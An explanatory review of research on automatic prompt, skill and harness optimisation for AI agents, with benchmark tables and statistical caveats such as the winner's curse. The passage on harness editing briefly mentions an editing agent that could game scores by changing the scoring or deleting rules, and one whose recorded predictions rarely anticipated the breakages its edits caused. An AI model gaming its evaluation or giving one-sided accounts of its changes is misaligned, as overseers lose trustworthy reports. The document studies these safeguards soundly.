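For an agent that answers questions from Wikipedia, this method produced a sensible half-page prompt with a role, two tools, three steps and an answer format. The prompt couldn't include lessons from failures, because the agent had not run yet. Optimisation later added an instruction to give full official names, such as "Cincinnati metropolitan area" and not just "Cincinnati". This matters because the benchmark gives no credit for an answer that doesn't match the reference.

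Gaps in the description also affect the draft. If the shop's developer writes "within 30 days" without saying when the period starts, the model may copy the phrase or choose a starting date itself. An invented date is harder to notice because the finished sentence looks like shop policy.

Anthropic and OpenAI have offered prompt generators in their developer tools since 2024. The developer describes the task in a sentence or two and gets back a full prompt. OpenAI also published the meta-prompt behind its generator, which includes an instruction to preserve any guidelines and examples the user supplied. These tools structure the prompt, but the developer still has to judge its content.

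### Briefs for sub-agents

*How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, June 2025) describes a system in which a model writes instructions for other models. A lead agent divides a research question into parts, starts several sub-agents that search at the same time, and combines their findings. It writes each sub-agent's instructions during the task.

At first the lead agent wrote short briefs, such as a request to research the semiconductor shortage. One sub-agent investigated the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. Early versions also started as many as 50 sub-agents for simple questions. Such waste is expensive, because Anthropic's multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as ordinary chats.

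Anthropic responded by adding rules to the lead agent's prompt. Every brief had to include an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and the limits of the task. Other rules based the number of sub-agents on the difficulty of the question. People still controlled the briefs, but only through general rules for writing them.

A vague brief is so harmful because it is usually the only information the sub-agent has. In one of Bai and Shi's teams, a manager and three workers fix software bugs. Each worker receives only the manager's current message, not the earlier conversation or the other workers' results. The manager's prompt includes the warning "Workers are isolated; you must provide clear, self-contained instructions."

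Suppose the returns agent sends its photo inspector the brief "Check this photo." The inspector might describe the picture, estimate the cost of a repair or approve a refund. A usable brief is longer:

> The customer says the left brake lever arrived cracked. Say whether the photo shows a crack in the lever, and whether the lever has marks from being fitted to a bicycle. Answer yes, no or unclear to each. Do not decide on the return.

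When models rewrite prompts, they can also blur a clear division of labour. In Bai and Shi's starting prompts, one worker searches the code, another edits it and a third runs tests. The optimised prompts list tools for writing files and running commands under both the searcher and the editor, and the searcher's prompt no longer includes "Do not edit files." The manager's tool list no longer includes the three tools for delegating work, although its prompt still includes an instruction to delegate.

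According to Bai and Shi, optimisation didn't change the available tools. If the printed pairs come from the same set-up, the optimised prompts describe tools that the agents didn't have. Comparing the tools listed in the prompt with the real ones would reveal the mismatch.

A person usually sees a sub-agent's brief only in the trace, after the work is finished, so the main safeguard is the lead agent's check of the result. Bai and Shi's manager agent reads the changed files and the test report, and sends the work back if something is wrong.

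### Lessons that an agent adds to its own instructions

A sub-agent's brief lasts only until its task ends. Other agents keep their instructions across tasks and revise them from experience. The simplest way to do this is to give a model the current instructions and the latest trace, and have it rewrite the instructions in full.

This method carries a danger that Qizheng Zhang and colleagues called context collapse in *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025). In their example, an agent that operated everyday apps had built up about 18,000 tokens of instructions and was getting about 67% of tasks right. The next rewrite cut the instructions to about 120 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57%, below the score of about 64% that the agent had achieved before it had any accumulated instructions.

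Lessons can also disappear gradually. Suppose each full rewrite preserves any given lesson with a probability of 0.98. The chance that the lesson survives 50 rewrites is

$$
0.98^{50}\approx 0.36 .
$$

Agentic Context Engineering (ACE) avoids full rewrites by storing the instructions as a list of short entries, called a playbook:

1. The agent attempts a task with the current playbook.
2. A model reads the trace and works out what helped and what went wrong.
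3. Another model call turns these lessons into a few new or revised entries.
4. Ordinary software merges the entries into the playbook and removes near-duplicates.

An entry for the returns agent might look like this:

> [returns-014] Helpful: 6. Harmful: 1. Count the 30 days from the delivery date, not the order date.

The counters record how often the entry helped or misled the agent. Editing this entry leaves the others unchanged, and the model writes only a few dozen tokens instead of 18,000. A person can also delete a bad lesson on its own.

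Zhang and colleagues reported average gains from ACE of 10.6% on agent tasks and 8.6% on financial ones. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) found no such benefit when they compared ACE with their own method. On 89 command-line tasks, their starting agent succeeded 69.7% of the time and the agent with an ACE playbook 68.9%, a difference of less than one task. On a second set of 500 coding tasks, the playbook raised token use by 29% and again brought no gain. These results suggest that ACE's benefit depends on the task and on how much the agent can already do, though Lin, Liu and colleagues had little reason to tune a rival method carefully.

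### Optimising the prompt that writes prompts

When a model revises instructions, it usually follows a meta-prompt written by a person. Tao, Wu and Wong (2026), in *SePO*, optimised the meta-prompt too. They call the model that rewrites prompts the prompt agent, and they use search to improve its system prompt as they would any other prompt.

SePO has two stages. In the first, the prompt agent improves its own prompt:

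1. Pick a version of the prompt agent's prompt from an archive.
2. Run the prompt agent with that version and have it write a better one.
3. Score the new version by how much it helps the prompt agent improve prompts for a pool of tasks.
4. Add the new version to the archive if it scores at least as well as the one it came from.

After ten attempts, SePO keeps the best version and stops changing it. In the second stage, the prompt agent uses that version to improve the prompt for one task, again with ten attempts. For each rewrite, the prompt agent reads 16 examples, about half of them failures. Tao and colleagues include successes because a model that reads only failures tends to overcorrect for unusual cases.

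Like GEPA, SePO doesn't always build on the best version so far. It picks version $a$ with probability

$$
P(a)\propto \exp\!\left(\frac{s_a-s_{\max}}{\tau}\right)\cdot\frac{1}{(1+c_a)^{0.4}}
$$

where $s_a$ is its score, $s_{\max}$ is the highest score in the archive, $\tau$ sets how strongly the search favours high scores, and $c_a$ is the number of rewrites that have already started from $a$. If two versions have the same score but one has produced three rewrites and the other none, SePO picks the used one only 57% as often, because $4^{-0.4}\approx 0.57$.

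The hand-written starting prompt instructed the prompt agent to analyse the results, propose edits and select the most valuable ones. The evolved version adds five principles. One forbids telling an agent to be concise or to skip reasoning steps. Another calls for "targeted additions rather than sweeping structural overhauls", a rule similar to the one behind ACE. The prompt also includes a warning about mixing up "diameter vs. radius", which looks like a leftover from a training problem.

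Tao and colleagues tested SePO on five benchmarks of maths, science, coding and puzzles. DeepSeek-V3.2 did the tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote the prompts. The scores are averages over the five benchmarks and five runs:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Hand-written prompt | 71.89 |
| TextGrad | 70.39 |
| SePO, building only on the latest version | 72.64 |
| SePO with a hand-written prompt for the prompt agent | 74.94 |
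| Full SePO | 76.38 |

Full SePO beat the hand-written prompts by 4.49 points. When the prompt agent kept its original prompt, the lead was still 3.05 points, so evolving that prompt added 1.44 points, about half of them from a single set of visual puzzles. The archive contributed more, since removing it lowered the average by 3.74 points.

The evolved prompt may also depend on practice with similar tasks. When the practice pool contained nothing related to the visual puzzles, accuracy on them was 4.95 points lower. Subtracting this from the main result gives 38.4%, below the 39.8% that the prompt agent reached with its hand-written prompt. On maths and science questions, the same calculation leaves the evolved prompt ahead by 0.3 points or less. Tao and colleagues conclude that the prompt agent learned a general skill, because it still beat the hand-written task prompts. This is weak evidence,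 because most of that lead came from the ordinary search.

The first stage cost $37.14, which a developer could spread over many tasks. The second stage cost $2.41 to $15.51 per task, compared with $14.75 to $26.52 for TextGrad.

### Rewriting tools and workflow as well

A prompt is one part of an agent's harness, which is everything around the model that a developer can edit. The harness also includes tools, stored lessons and middleware, which is code that runs between the model's steps. Middleware can make the agent check its work before it finishes. Lin and colleagues let a model edit every part of the harness for a coding agent that began with a minimal prompt and a single tool for running commands.

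Each round of their method has five steps:

1. Run the agent at least twice on every task.
2. Compare the results with the predictions from the previous round, and undo edits that didn't work.
3. Have a second agent read the traces and write a report on each task.
4. Have a third agent edit the harness. For every edit, it records the evidence, the suspected cause, the tasks it expects to fix and the tasks the edit might break.
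5. Save the new version, so that anyone can reverse a single edit later.

The editing agent can't change the scoring, switch to another model or delete the original rules in the system prompt. Those changes would be easy ways to raise the score without improving the harness.

Ten rounds took about 32 hours and raised the success rate with GPT-5.4 from 69.7% to 77.0%. To find out where the gain came from, Lin and colleagues added each evolved part to the starting agent by itself:

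| What they added to the starting agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69.7% |
| Evolved system prompt | 67.4% |
| Evolved middleware | 71.9% |
| Evolved tools | 73.0% |
| Evolved long-term memory | 75.3% |
| All four | 77.0% |

The system prompt was the only part that didn't help. The score was 2.3 points lower with it, a difference of four runs out of 178 (two on each of 89 tasks), so the result shows no sign of a benefit but doesn't prove harm. The 79 added lines may have needed the new tools and middleware to be useful, but Lin and colleagues didn't test the full system without those lines.

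Written instructions were useful in the long-term memory, which holds 12 text lessons about specific situations, such as how to package source code or leave a margin when a task sets a speed limit. These lessons helped more than 79 lines of general working rules. All these figures come from the same tasks that guided the edits, so they probably overstate the gain on new tasks.

In its recorded predictions, the editing agent anticipated about half of the tasks that went from failure to success after its changes, but only about one in nine of those that went from success to failure. A developer who reads its explanation of an edit will therefore learn more about the intended benefit than about the risk.

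*FAPO* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2026) also lets an agent change more than prompts, but only when prompt edits seem to have reached their limit. It uses Claude Code to improve a pipeline, a program that calls a model in several steps. Claude Code runs the pipeline, traces each failure to a step and proposes one change. A separate reviewing agent checks that the change is within the permitted scope, doesn't leak test data and works with the existing scorer. Claude Code can read individual training cases but sees only total scores for the validation and test sets.

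On HotpotQA, which accepts only exact answers, Claude Code sorted the pipeline's failures into 13 wordy answers, 8 refusals to answer and 17 wrong answers. A simple rule to keep answers short raised the validation score from about 39% to 65.7%, and a rule to always give an answer raised it to 70.3%. Much of this improvement came from giving answers in the form the metric required.

Kassianik and colleagues compared FAPO with GEPA on six benchmarks and three models. On two of the benchmarks, FAPO went on to change the pipeline itself. The averages below come from their published scores.

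| What FAPO changed | Comparisons | FAPO ahead | Average lead over GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 12 | 9 | 4.3 points |
| The pipeline as well | 6 | 6 | 33.8 points |

The six comparisons with pipeline changes account for about 80% of FAPO's total lead. FAPO added more searches for a task that requires evidence from several articles. It added code that forces answers to meet the constraints in a test of precise instructions. Code can reliably remove every comma from an answer, but a model told to "use no commas" will sometimes include them.

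GEPA wasn't allowed to change the pipeline, so these six comparisons show the value of doing so rather than of better prompt writing. The improved pipelines also contain new prompts, though, and the published scores don't separate their effect. Results varied greatly between repeated runs because some runs never found a useful change to the pipeline.

### Project files written by developers and by models

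The search methods above compare one machine-written text with another. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) directly compares instructions written by people with those written by models. It studies project instruction files, which are called CLAUDE.md in Claude Code and AGENTS.md in many other agents. Several agents have a command that makes the model explore the project and write this file itself.

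Gloaguen and colleagues collected 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had supplied such a file. Four agents attempted each task three times: with no file, with a file written by the agent's own model, and with the developers' file. The table gives the success rate, with the average cost per task in brackets.

| Agent's model | No file | Model-written file | Developers' file |
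|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% ($1.15) | 65.2% ($1.33) | 70.3% ($1.30) |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2% ($0.38) | 68.1% ($0.57) | 68.1% ($0.54) |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% ($0.18) | 50.7% ($0.20) | 55.8% ($0.19) |
| Qwen3 30B Coder | 45.7% ($0.13) | 47.1% ($0.15) | 53.6% ($0.15) |
| Average success rate | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

Neither kind of file made a statistically significant difference compared with no file. The developers' files beat the model-written ones by about four percentage points (p = 0.038), but this is modest evidence because it was one of four comparisons and would not remain significant after a strict correction for multiple tests. The rise in cost is much clearer. On another 300 tasks from popular projects, model-written files again left the success rate almost unchanged and raised the cost by 20%.

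The files affected how the agents worked. Agents used a package manager called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more code, which explains much of the extra cost. Removing the instructions on testing from the model-written files cut GPT-5.2's cost by about a fifth on the 138 tasks, with no significant change in its success rate.

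Most of the model-written files included an overview of the project, but it didn't help agents find the relevant code sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues suspected that the files mainly repeated existing documentation. When they deleted that documentation, the model-written files raised success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. An agent can usually read for itself the material that a model would summarise, but developers can add things that nobody has written down, such as a convention the team agreed on in a meeting.

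Having a stronger model write the file didn't reliably help either. Files by Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 improved the weaker agents' results on the popular projects but lowered them on the lesser-known ones. The study measured only whether the code passed its tests, not whether it followed a team's style. All four models are also well behind today's best, and the models that wrote files couldn't test and revise them.

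### Skills written by people and by models

An agent can also load instructions only when it needs them, for example from skills. A skill is a folder with a main instruction file and sometimes scripts or reference material. The agent sees only the skill's name and description at first, then decides whether to open it. The returns agent might have one skill for damaged goods and another for trade buyers.

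*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested skills on 87 tasks from fields such as science, finance and software. Skills that people had selected and checked raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 combinations of model and agent software. For three of these combinations, the agent also had to write its own skills and then solve the task with only those.

| Agent | No skills | Skills it wrote itself | Curated skills |
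|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Skills that agents wrote for themselves lowered the success rate in all three cases. Li and colleagues traced this to three problems: agents sometimes didn't open the skills they had written, writing the skills took effort away from the task, and some skills contained mistakes stated with confidence.

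The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. *SoK*, a review of research on agent skills, quotes an earlier version of SkillsBench (2026) in which self-written skills lowered the average by only 1.3 points. The benefit of curated skills was about the same in both versions, but it is probably smaller in ordinary work because Li and colleagues rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference.

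A skill helps only if the agent opens it. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), Claude loaded skills in 62% of runs when the right ones were already available, and in 44% when it had to search a collection of 34,000. SkillsBench found that agents usually did open the supplied skills, so whether they do seems to depend on the set-up. A developer can check by counting how often a skill's file appears in the traces.

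Models write much better skills when they can test them. Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, extended SePO's idea from prompts to skills. A model reads the traces of failed attempts, proposes up to four new versions of a skill and submits each to an independent reviewing agent. Its instructions for doing this are also a skill, which it had improved earlier by the same method. On 83 SkillsBench tasks, GPT-6 Luna in Codex had these success rates:

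| Skills available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| Written by the agent without testing | 42.9% |
| Curated by people | 56.4% |
| Optimised, with the original instructions for improving skills | 55.9% |
| Optimised, with the improved instructions | 60.7% |

The gap between 42.9% and 60.7% suggests that feedback matters more than whether the author is a person or a model. The lead over people is less secure, because it amounts to between three and four tasks out of 83 and the optimiser practised on a dataset built around the same benchmark tasks. SkillsBench requires its human contributors to write skills for a general class of problems, without reference to the test tasks, so they had no comparable chance to revise their work.

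## Whether optimised prompts work better on new cases

Tao and colleagues ran their skill optimiser on material similar to its test, but a developer needs instructions that work on new cases. The score an optimiser reports for its best prompt is a poor guide to how well that prompt will work on them, because choosing the highest of many scores favours prompts that scored well partly by luck.

### Why the best prompt looks better than it is

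Suppose an optimiser writes 100 prompts for the returns agent, and every one of them would handle exactly 70% of future requests correctly. The optimiser tries each prompt on 20 requests. A typical prompt gets 14 right, but a few get 18 or 19 by chance, and the optimiser returns one of those. If the prompts' scores are independent, the expected best score is

$$
\mathbb{E}[\text{best}]=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n}\Big(1-P(X<s)^{K}\Big)
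$$

where $n$ is the number of requests, $K$ is the number of prompts and $X$ is the number of requests that one prompt gets right. A single prompt has a 3.5% chance of getting at least 18 right, but the chance that at least one of 100 prompts does so is 97%. The sum comes to 18.6 requests out of 20, or 93%. The winner looks 23 points better than it is.

The same calculation for other sizes shows what reduces the error:

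| Requests per prompt | Expected best of 10 prompts | Expected best of 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 85% | 93% |
| 100 | 77% | 81% |
| 500 | 73% | 75% |

Adding requests reduces the error much more than testing fewer prompts does. The error is usually smaller than in the table, because all the candidates are tested on the same requests. Two prompts that differ by one sentence will mostly succeed and fail on the same ones, so luck alone can't make one score much higher than the other.

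Statisticians call this error the winner's curse. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, developed a correction that gives a valid range for the winner's true performance from the same data. A simpler remedy is to test the winner on a separate set, where its expected score is the true 70%. As *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains, the separate set keeps the choice of prompt from biasing the final estimate. It no longer prevents that bias if the developer looks at the result, chooses another prompt and tests again on the same requests.

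Small validation sets also make it hard to choose between prompts. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each got 16 of 24 development examples right, but their accuracy differed by 8.3 percentage points on 120 new examples. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), six to nine candidates tied for the best score in MIPROv2 runs with 16 validation examples. MIPROv2 kept the first, which was the seed prompt.

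The same experiments show that validation and test scores can differ simply because the validation examples are unusually easy or hard. In one set of runs, the seed program's validation score ranged from 30 points too low to 7 points too high, depending on which 16 examples were used. The seed had not been chosen for its score, so this error came only from the difficulty of the sample. A fair comparison therefore requires scoring the old and new prompts on the same test set.

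### How much of a gain survives

Choosing prompts by score still helps somewhat on new questions. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026), prompts chosen by searches on small samples beat the average candidate by a median of 1.7 points on questions the searches had not used.

*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) compared gains on validation and test examples. GPT-5 read the mistakes of two smaller models and rewrote their prompts for up to three rounds. Each task had 14 to 32 validation examples. In the 17 runs that returned a new prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on validation examples and 5.2 points on test examples, so the test gain was about two thirds of the validation gain.

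Results varied widely around the average. On a legal task about hearsay, GPT-4.1 Mini gained 20 points in validation but only 2 in the test, which is one question out of 49. On a benchmark of precise instructions, it gained more in the test (23.8 points) than in validation (14.3). Three of the 12 runs with a validation gain lost accuracy in the test. The method never returns to the seed prompt once it has accepted an edit, which makes such losses more likely.

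Mitra and Mahmud also counted the answers that changed. On the hearsay task, the overall score changed by only one question with each model, but 13 answers changed with one model and 17 with the other. A new prompt for the returns agent could similarly handle late deliveries better and expensive orders worse, with little change in the overall score. When the optimiser also received a list of the answers its last edit had fixed and broken, about 40% fewer answers changed during training, but test accuracy did not improve.

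### When optimisation makes little difference

The most pessimistic results come from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*. They ran six optimisers on four tasks, three times each, with Claude Haiku 4.5. This made 72 runs, and 49% of them ended with a prompt that scored below the untuned one. Each run tried about 100 prompts on 20 training questions and tested the winner on 100 new questions. The table gives the average change in test score, in points, with the untuned prompt's score in brackets after each task:

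| Method | Feedback-Bench (82.4) | HelpSteer2 (68.0) | WildBench (68.9) | XSum (76.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APE | −0.1 | +1.3 | −0.9 | +0.6 |
| OPRO | −1.0 | +5.8 | +0.1 | −1.3 |
| EvoPrompt | −0.4 | +6.8 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| PromptBreeder | +1.1 | +6.6 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| Bootstrapping, as in DSPy | −0.5 | +1.8 | −3.8 | +0.2 |
| PROSE, their own method | −0.3 | +6.4 | +0.7 | −0.1 |

All six methods raised scores on HelpSteer2, by up to 6.8 points. On the other three tasks, the best average gain was 1.1 points and most changes were smaller. The clearest loss was 3.8 points, from bootstrapping on WildBench. If the new prompts had made no real difference on these three tasks, about half the runs would still have scored below the untuned prompt by chance. The study is therefore better evidence that optimisation often had little effect than that it often did serious harm.

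The 49% failure rate covers runs on all four tasks, although the paper's conclusion applies it only to the three tasks without clear gains. If every HelpSteer2 run improved, as the averages suggest, all the failures were on the other three tasks, where about 65% of runs failed.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the exception to a format that the model "can produce but does not default to". In HelpSteer2, the model must grade answers against a rubric and return the result as JSON, but Haiku writes prose unless told otherwise. The three methods that gained more than six points all found this structure. The other tasks accept free text, which Haiku already writes well. A developer who knew the required format could presumably have got much of the gain by adding one sentence to request it. The study's design included a hand-written prompt, but its results tables have no row for it.

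Results from other studies fit this explanation. FAPO's large early gain on HotpotQA came from keeping answers short enough to match the reference. MIPRO's search improved accuracy on the iris task partly by correcting a misspelled label.

Zhang and colleagues use this pattern to derive a test that takes ten minutes and costs about $5. A developer writes or generates 10 to 20 prompts and compares the best one with the untuned prompt on 20 held-out questions. If the best prompt scores more than two points higher, a full search is worth running. The rule separated HelpSteer2 from the other three tasks, but they set the threshold using the same four tasks.

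The winner's curse makes the rule unreliable with so few questions. The best of 20 equally good prompts with a true accuracy of 70% would score about 88% on 20 pass-or-fail questions if their scores were independent. Graded scores and shared questions reduce this overestimate, but are unlikely to bring it below two points. The rule is still useful with a larger sample, or if the developer rescores the winner on fresh questions before deciding.

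The version of Zhang and colleagues' paper in the programme of ICML, a machine learning conference, has the same abstract and figures. One limit of the study is that the optimisers had only 20 training questions, which Zhang and colleagues defend as typical of what developers have. The study also used only two models, both mid-tier or cheaper, and different tasks benefited with the second, Amazon Nova Lite. All six methods search mainly by score. Zhang and colleagues criticise the assumptions behind TextGrad but did not test it or GEPA, so their results provide little evidence about optimisers that read the agent's failures.

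### A gain that held up on new topics

Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, tested GEPA with about as little data and found a clear gain. Their system searches a collection of news articles and writes reports with citations. One agent plans and writes, another does the research, and GEPA optimised the system prompts of both. The agents ran on GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.5 rewrote the prompts.

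They used 24 tasks for training, 24 for validation and 500 for testing, with no topic in more than one set. The score for each report was

$$
R=g\,\big(w_1\,\text{link}+w_2\,\text{relevance}+w_3\,\text{support}+w_4\,\text{numbering}\big)
$$

where $g$ is 0 if the answer is wrong. The other terms measure whether the cited pages exist, whether they are about the claim, whether they support it, and whether the numbering is correct. The weights $w$ make the highest possible score 1.

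They ran the whole search three times:

| Run | Validation gain | Test gain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.202 | 0.079 | 0.123 |
| 2 | 0.290 | 0.130 | 0.160 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.112 | 0.034 |
| Average | 0.213 | 0.107 | 0.106 |

The test gain was statistically significant in every run, but only about half as large as the validation gain. In the first run, 287 of the 500 tests improved and 147 got worse.

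Memorised answers are an unlikely explanation for the difference between the validation and test gains, because the validation tasks covered different topics from the training tasks. GEPA's rewriting model had copied training questions and their answers into the prompts, where they took up 52% of the planner's text and 39% of the researcher's. These copied answers seem to have been useless even for the questions they came from. When Lumer and colleagues tested the winning prompts on the 24 training questions, the gain was 0.090, close to the test gain and far below the validation gain of 0.202.

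A likely reason is that the agent already answered 92% of those questions correctly, so it could improve mostly in its citations. Some of the copied answers were also wrong. In a job where the agent often lacks the facts, copied answers could raise the training score and then go out of date.

The winner's curse explains the difference better. In the first run, GEPA chose among seven candidates. The standard deviation of scores across tasks was about 0.29, so an average over 24 tasks has a standard error of about 0.06. If seven equally good candidates had independent scores, the best would score about 0.08 too high. The winner scored 0.874 in validation and 0.781 in the test, a drop of 0.093. The seed prompt also happened to score 0.03 lower in validation than in the test, which accounts for the rest of the difference.

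The useful edits were general rules: put the answer first, attach one citation to each claim, check that the cited page supports the claim, and cite only pages from the collection. Lumer and colleagues tested these rules by deleting the memorised answers from the winning prompt. On 100 tasks, the shortened prompt kept 0.047 of the total gain of 0.083, although neither the 0.047 nor the remaining 0.036 was statistically significant by itself. They describe the shortened prompt as a hand-written baseline, but they made it by cutting down GEPA's prompt. It therefore shows that a person can state the rules briefly, but not that a person would have thought of them.

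The test result also depended on the kind of feedback. GEPA's rewriting model normally received separate comments on links, relevance and support, and the resulting prompts gained 0.075. When it received a single number instead, they lost 0.021. Each figure is an average of only two runs, but the drop is consistent with the weak results of score-based methods in the coin-flip study.

Language models did most of the scoring, so part of the gain might have come from matching what those models score highly. The gain remained in a small check with a judge model from another company. The agent used about 32% more tokens per question, so the better reports also cost more.

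### Several agents and several prompts

Developers who optimise a team of agents have to decide whether to tune the prompts together. Zhang and colleagues tested this with pipelines of two agents, in which the second agent works from the first one's output. They wrote ten prompts for each agent and ran all 100 pairs on 30 questions, for three tasks and two models. This made 18,000 evaluations, which they analysed with the model

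$$
Y_{ijk}=\mu+q_k+a_i+b_j+(ab)_{ij}+\varepsilon_{ijk}
$$

Here $Y_{ijk}$ is the score on question $k$ with prompt $i$ for the first agent and prompt $j$ for the second. The term $\mu$ is the overall average, $q_k$ is the effect of the question, $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the effects of the two prompts, and $\varepsilon_{ijk}$ is noise. The interaction $(ab)_{ij}$ is what a pair of prompts adds beyond their separate effects. If it is zero for every pair, the best prompt for the second agent is the same whichever prompt the first one has.

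The interaction was never statistically significant. It accounted for 0.2% to 2.2% of the variation in scores, while question difficulty accounted for 19% to 91%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training has made models respond similarly to different phrasings, and that the second agent is therefore affected by the content it receives but hardly by how that content is phrased.

Choosing the best prompt for each agent separately gave a score within 3.3 points of the best pair's in every case. That pair had the highest of 100 scores, so luck exaggerates its lead. The result supports separate tuning for short pipelines whose agents pass each other ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues expect stronger interactions if agents share a database, exchange strict data formats, work in loops or form longer chains.

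Bai and Shi tested larger teams, most with four agents. They ran GEPA on nine tasks with the small model Qwen3.5-9B, using 25 training and 25 validation examples for each set-up. They optimised the prompts one at a time, keeping the others fixed.

| How the agents work together | Average change across nine tasks |
|---|---|
| One agent | +4.2 points |
| All agents exchange messages | +2.3 points |
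| A coordinator assigns work to the others | +1.6 points |
| Each agent passes its work to the next | +0.5 points |
| Agents work separately and vote | −0.5 points |

Individual results ranged from a gain of 24 points to a loss of 16. These are the extremes of dozens of results, so luck affects them more than it affects the averages. The 16-point loss was on maths problems, where a team of separate agents fell from 76% to 60%. Bai and Shi kept a new set of prompts only if it beat the original on the 25 validation examples, but this check did not prevent the loss.

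The 24-point gain came from a chain of agents built with the CrewAI framework, whose accuracy at calling functions rose from 60% to 84%. A chain built for the same task with another framework, LangGraph, fell from 84% to 80%. The optimiser had therefore brought a weak system up to the level where the other one started.

Gains were larger for coding (3.7 points on average) and tool use (4.3) than for reasoning (1.3). Bai and Shi suggest that code and tool calls give each agent a clear local job that an optimiser can improve and whose output the next agent can use. An improvement in one agent's reasoning can disappear when the team combines its answers.

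The format of messages between agents also seemed to matter. On two tasks, GEPA's average gain was 1.6 points when agents wrote freely and 4.3 points when they filled in a fixed form. However, GEPA mostly just made up for the lower starting scores of the teams using forms, which ended at 22.1%, compared with 22.8% for those that wrote freely. With an adapted version of MIPRO, the teams using forms finished ahead, at 24.1% compared with 21.3%.

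Larger teams benefited less. GEPA's average gain on the same two tasks fell from 2.4 points with two agents to 0.6 with four, then became a loss of 0.9 points with eight and 2.1 with ten. This may mean that interactions between prompts grow with the team, but Bai and Shi did not measure them as Zhang and colleagues did.

### Edits that help one task and harm another

A general rule in a prompt can be right for one kind of work and wrong for another. In *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, Gong and Wen (2026) looked for such patterns in 2,095 pairs of consecutive prompts from MIPROv2 searches. For each pair they recorded the type of edit and the change in accuracy. They weighted the pairs so that prompts with and without a given edit had similar starting points.

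Four associations remained after correction for the large number of comparisons:

| Edit | Type of task | Difference in accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|
| Added reminders such as "make sure to" or "do not" | Maths | −10.3 points |
| Added requests to be brief or simple | Logic | −8.3 points |
| More redundant or irrelevant material | Step-by-step tasks | −6.0 points |
| More prompts to monitor one's own reasoning | Step-by-step tasks | +6.2 points |

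The second row is consistent with the rule in SePO's evolved prompt against telling an agent to be concise. Brevity probably does harm when the model needs to write out its steps to answer correctly.

These associations may not be causal. An optimiser often adds reminders because the previous prompt was failing, and it usually changes several things at once. Accuracy on the maths tasks started at about 97%, so it could fall much further than it could rise. Most of the maths result came from one set of easy problems (64 edits), and it almost disappeared on the other set (14 edits). The findings are useful for choosing what to test, such as removing a new reminder and measuring again.

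Singh (2026), in *MAGE*, reports a much larger failure. With 30 training examples and the small model GPT-4o mini, these were the average scores on 50 hard school maths problems:

| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untuned | 62.4% |
| After GEPA | 34.0% |
| After MAGE, Singh's extension of GEPA | 46.4% |
| A fixed prompt for maths, with no optimisation | 70.0% |

Singh attributes GEPA's loss to overfitting. A few similar failures among the 30 examples may have pushed the prompt towards a narrow strategy. On a set of logic problems, GEPA scored 79.2%, the same as the untuned prompt, which OPRO had left unchanged.

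The maths result is weak evidence about GEPA itself. Singh wrote a separate version of it and describes no validation set. The published GEPA scores each accepted rewrite on validation examples and can return the starting prompt, which should usually prevent a loss of 28 points. Singh also reports that the untuned prompt scored about 33% during optimisation but 62.4% in the test. With 30 questions, chance is unlikely to explain such a gap. Something else may have differed between the two stages, such as how the model was run or its answers were read, and this could also partly explain GEPA's low score.

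The fixed prompt's result is easier to accept, because a developer who already knows a good way to approach the task can write it down without any examples. In the same study, a program prompted to reason step by step scored 71.1% before MIPROv2 optimised it and 68.9% afterwards, a difference well within the variation between runs. With little data, it therefore makes sense to work on the starting prompt before running a search.

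### Optimised judges in a customer-support system

The Brazilian bank Nubank, which has more than 100 million customers, used GEPA while building its support agents. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) reports that a customer satisfaction score was 37 points higher with a new agent for questions about card deliveries than with an earlier version, and that the share of customers who solved their problem without a human rose by 29 points.

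GEPA did not write that agent's prompt. It optimised the prompts of judge models, which check conversations for specific faults. Specialists labelled between 90 and 888 examples per judge and explained their decisions, and GEPA read the explanations. These are the accuracies on examples it had not used:

| What the judge checks | Always choosing the commoner label | Short hand-written prompt | Optimised prompt |
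|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to reissue a card | 51.1% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Verification of customer details | 77.8% | 68.9% | 88.9% |
| Use of delivery data | 56.6% | 58.1% | 73.0% |
| Concise replies | 51.1% | 74.0% | 76.9% |

All four judges improved on unseen cases, but the size of the gain is uncertain for the smallest test sets. The judge of customer details had about 27 test examples, and its optimised prompt got three more right than always choosing the more common label would have. The published margin of error for this judge is zero because it covers only variation between repeated runs, not the variation that would come from choosing different test examples.

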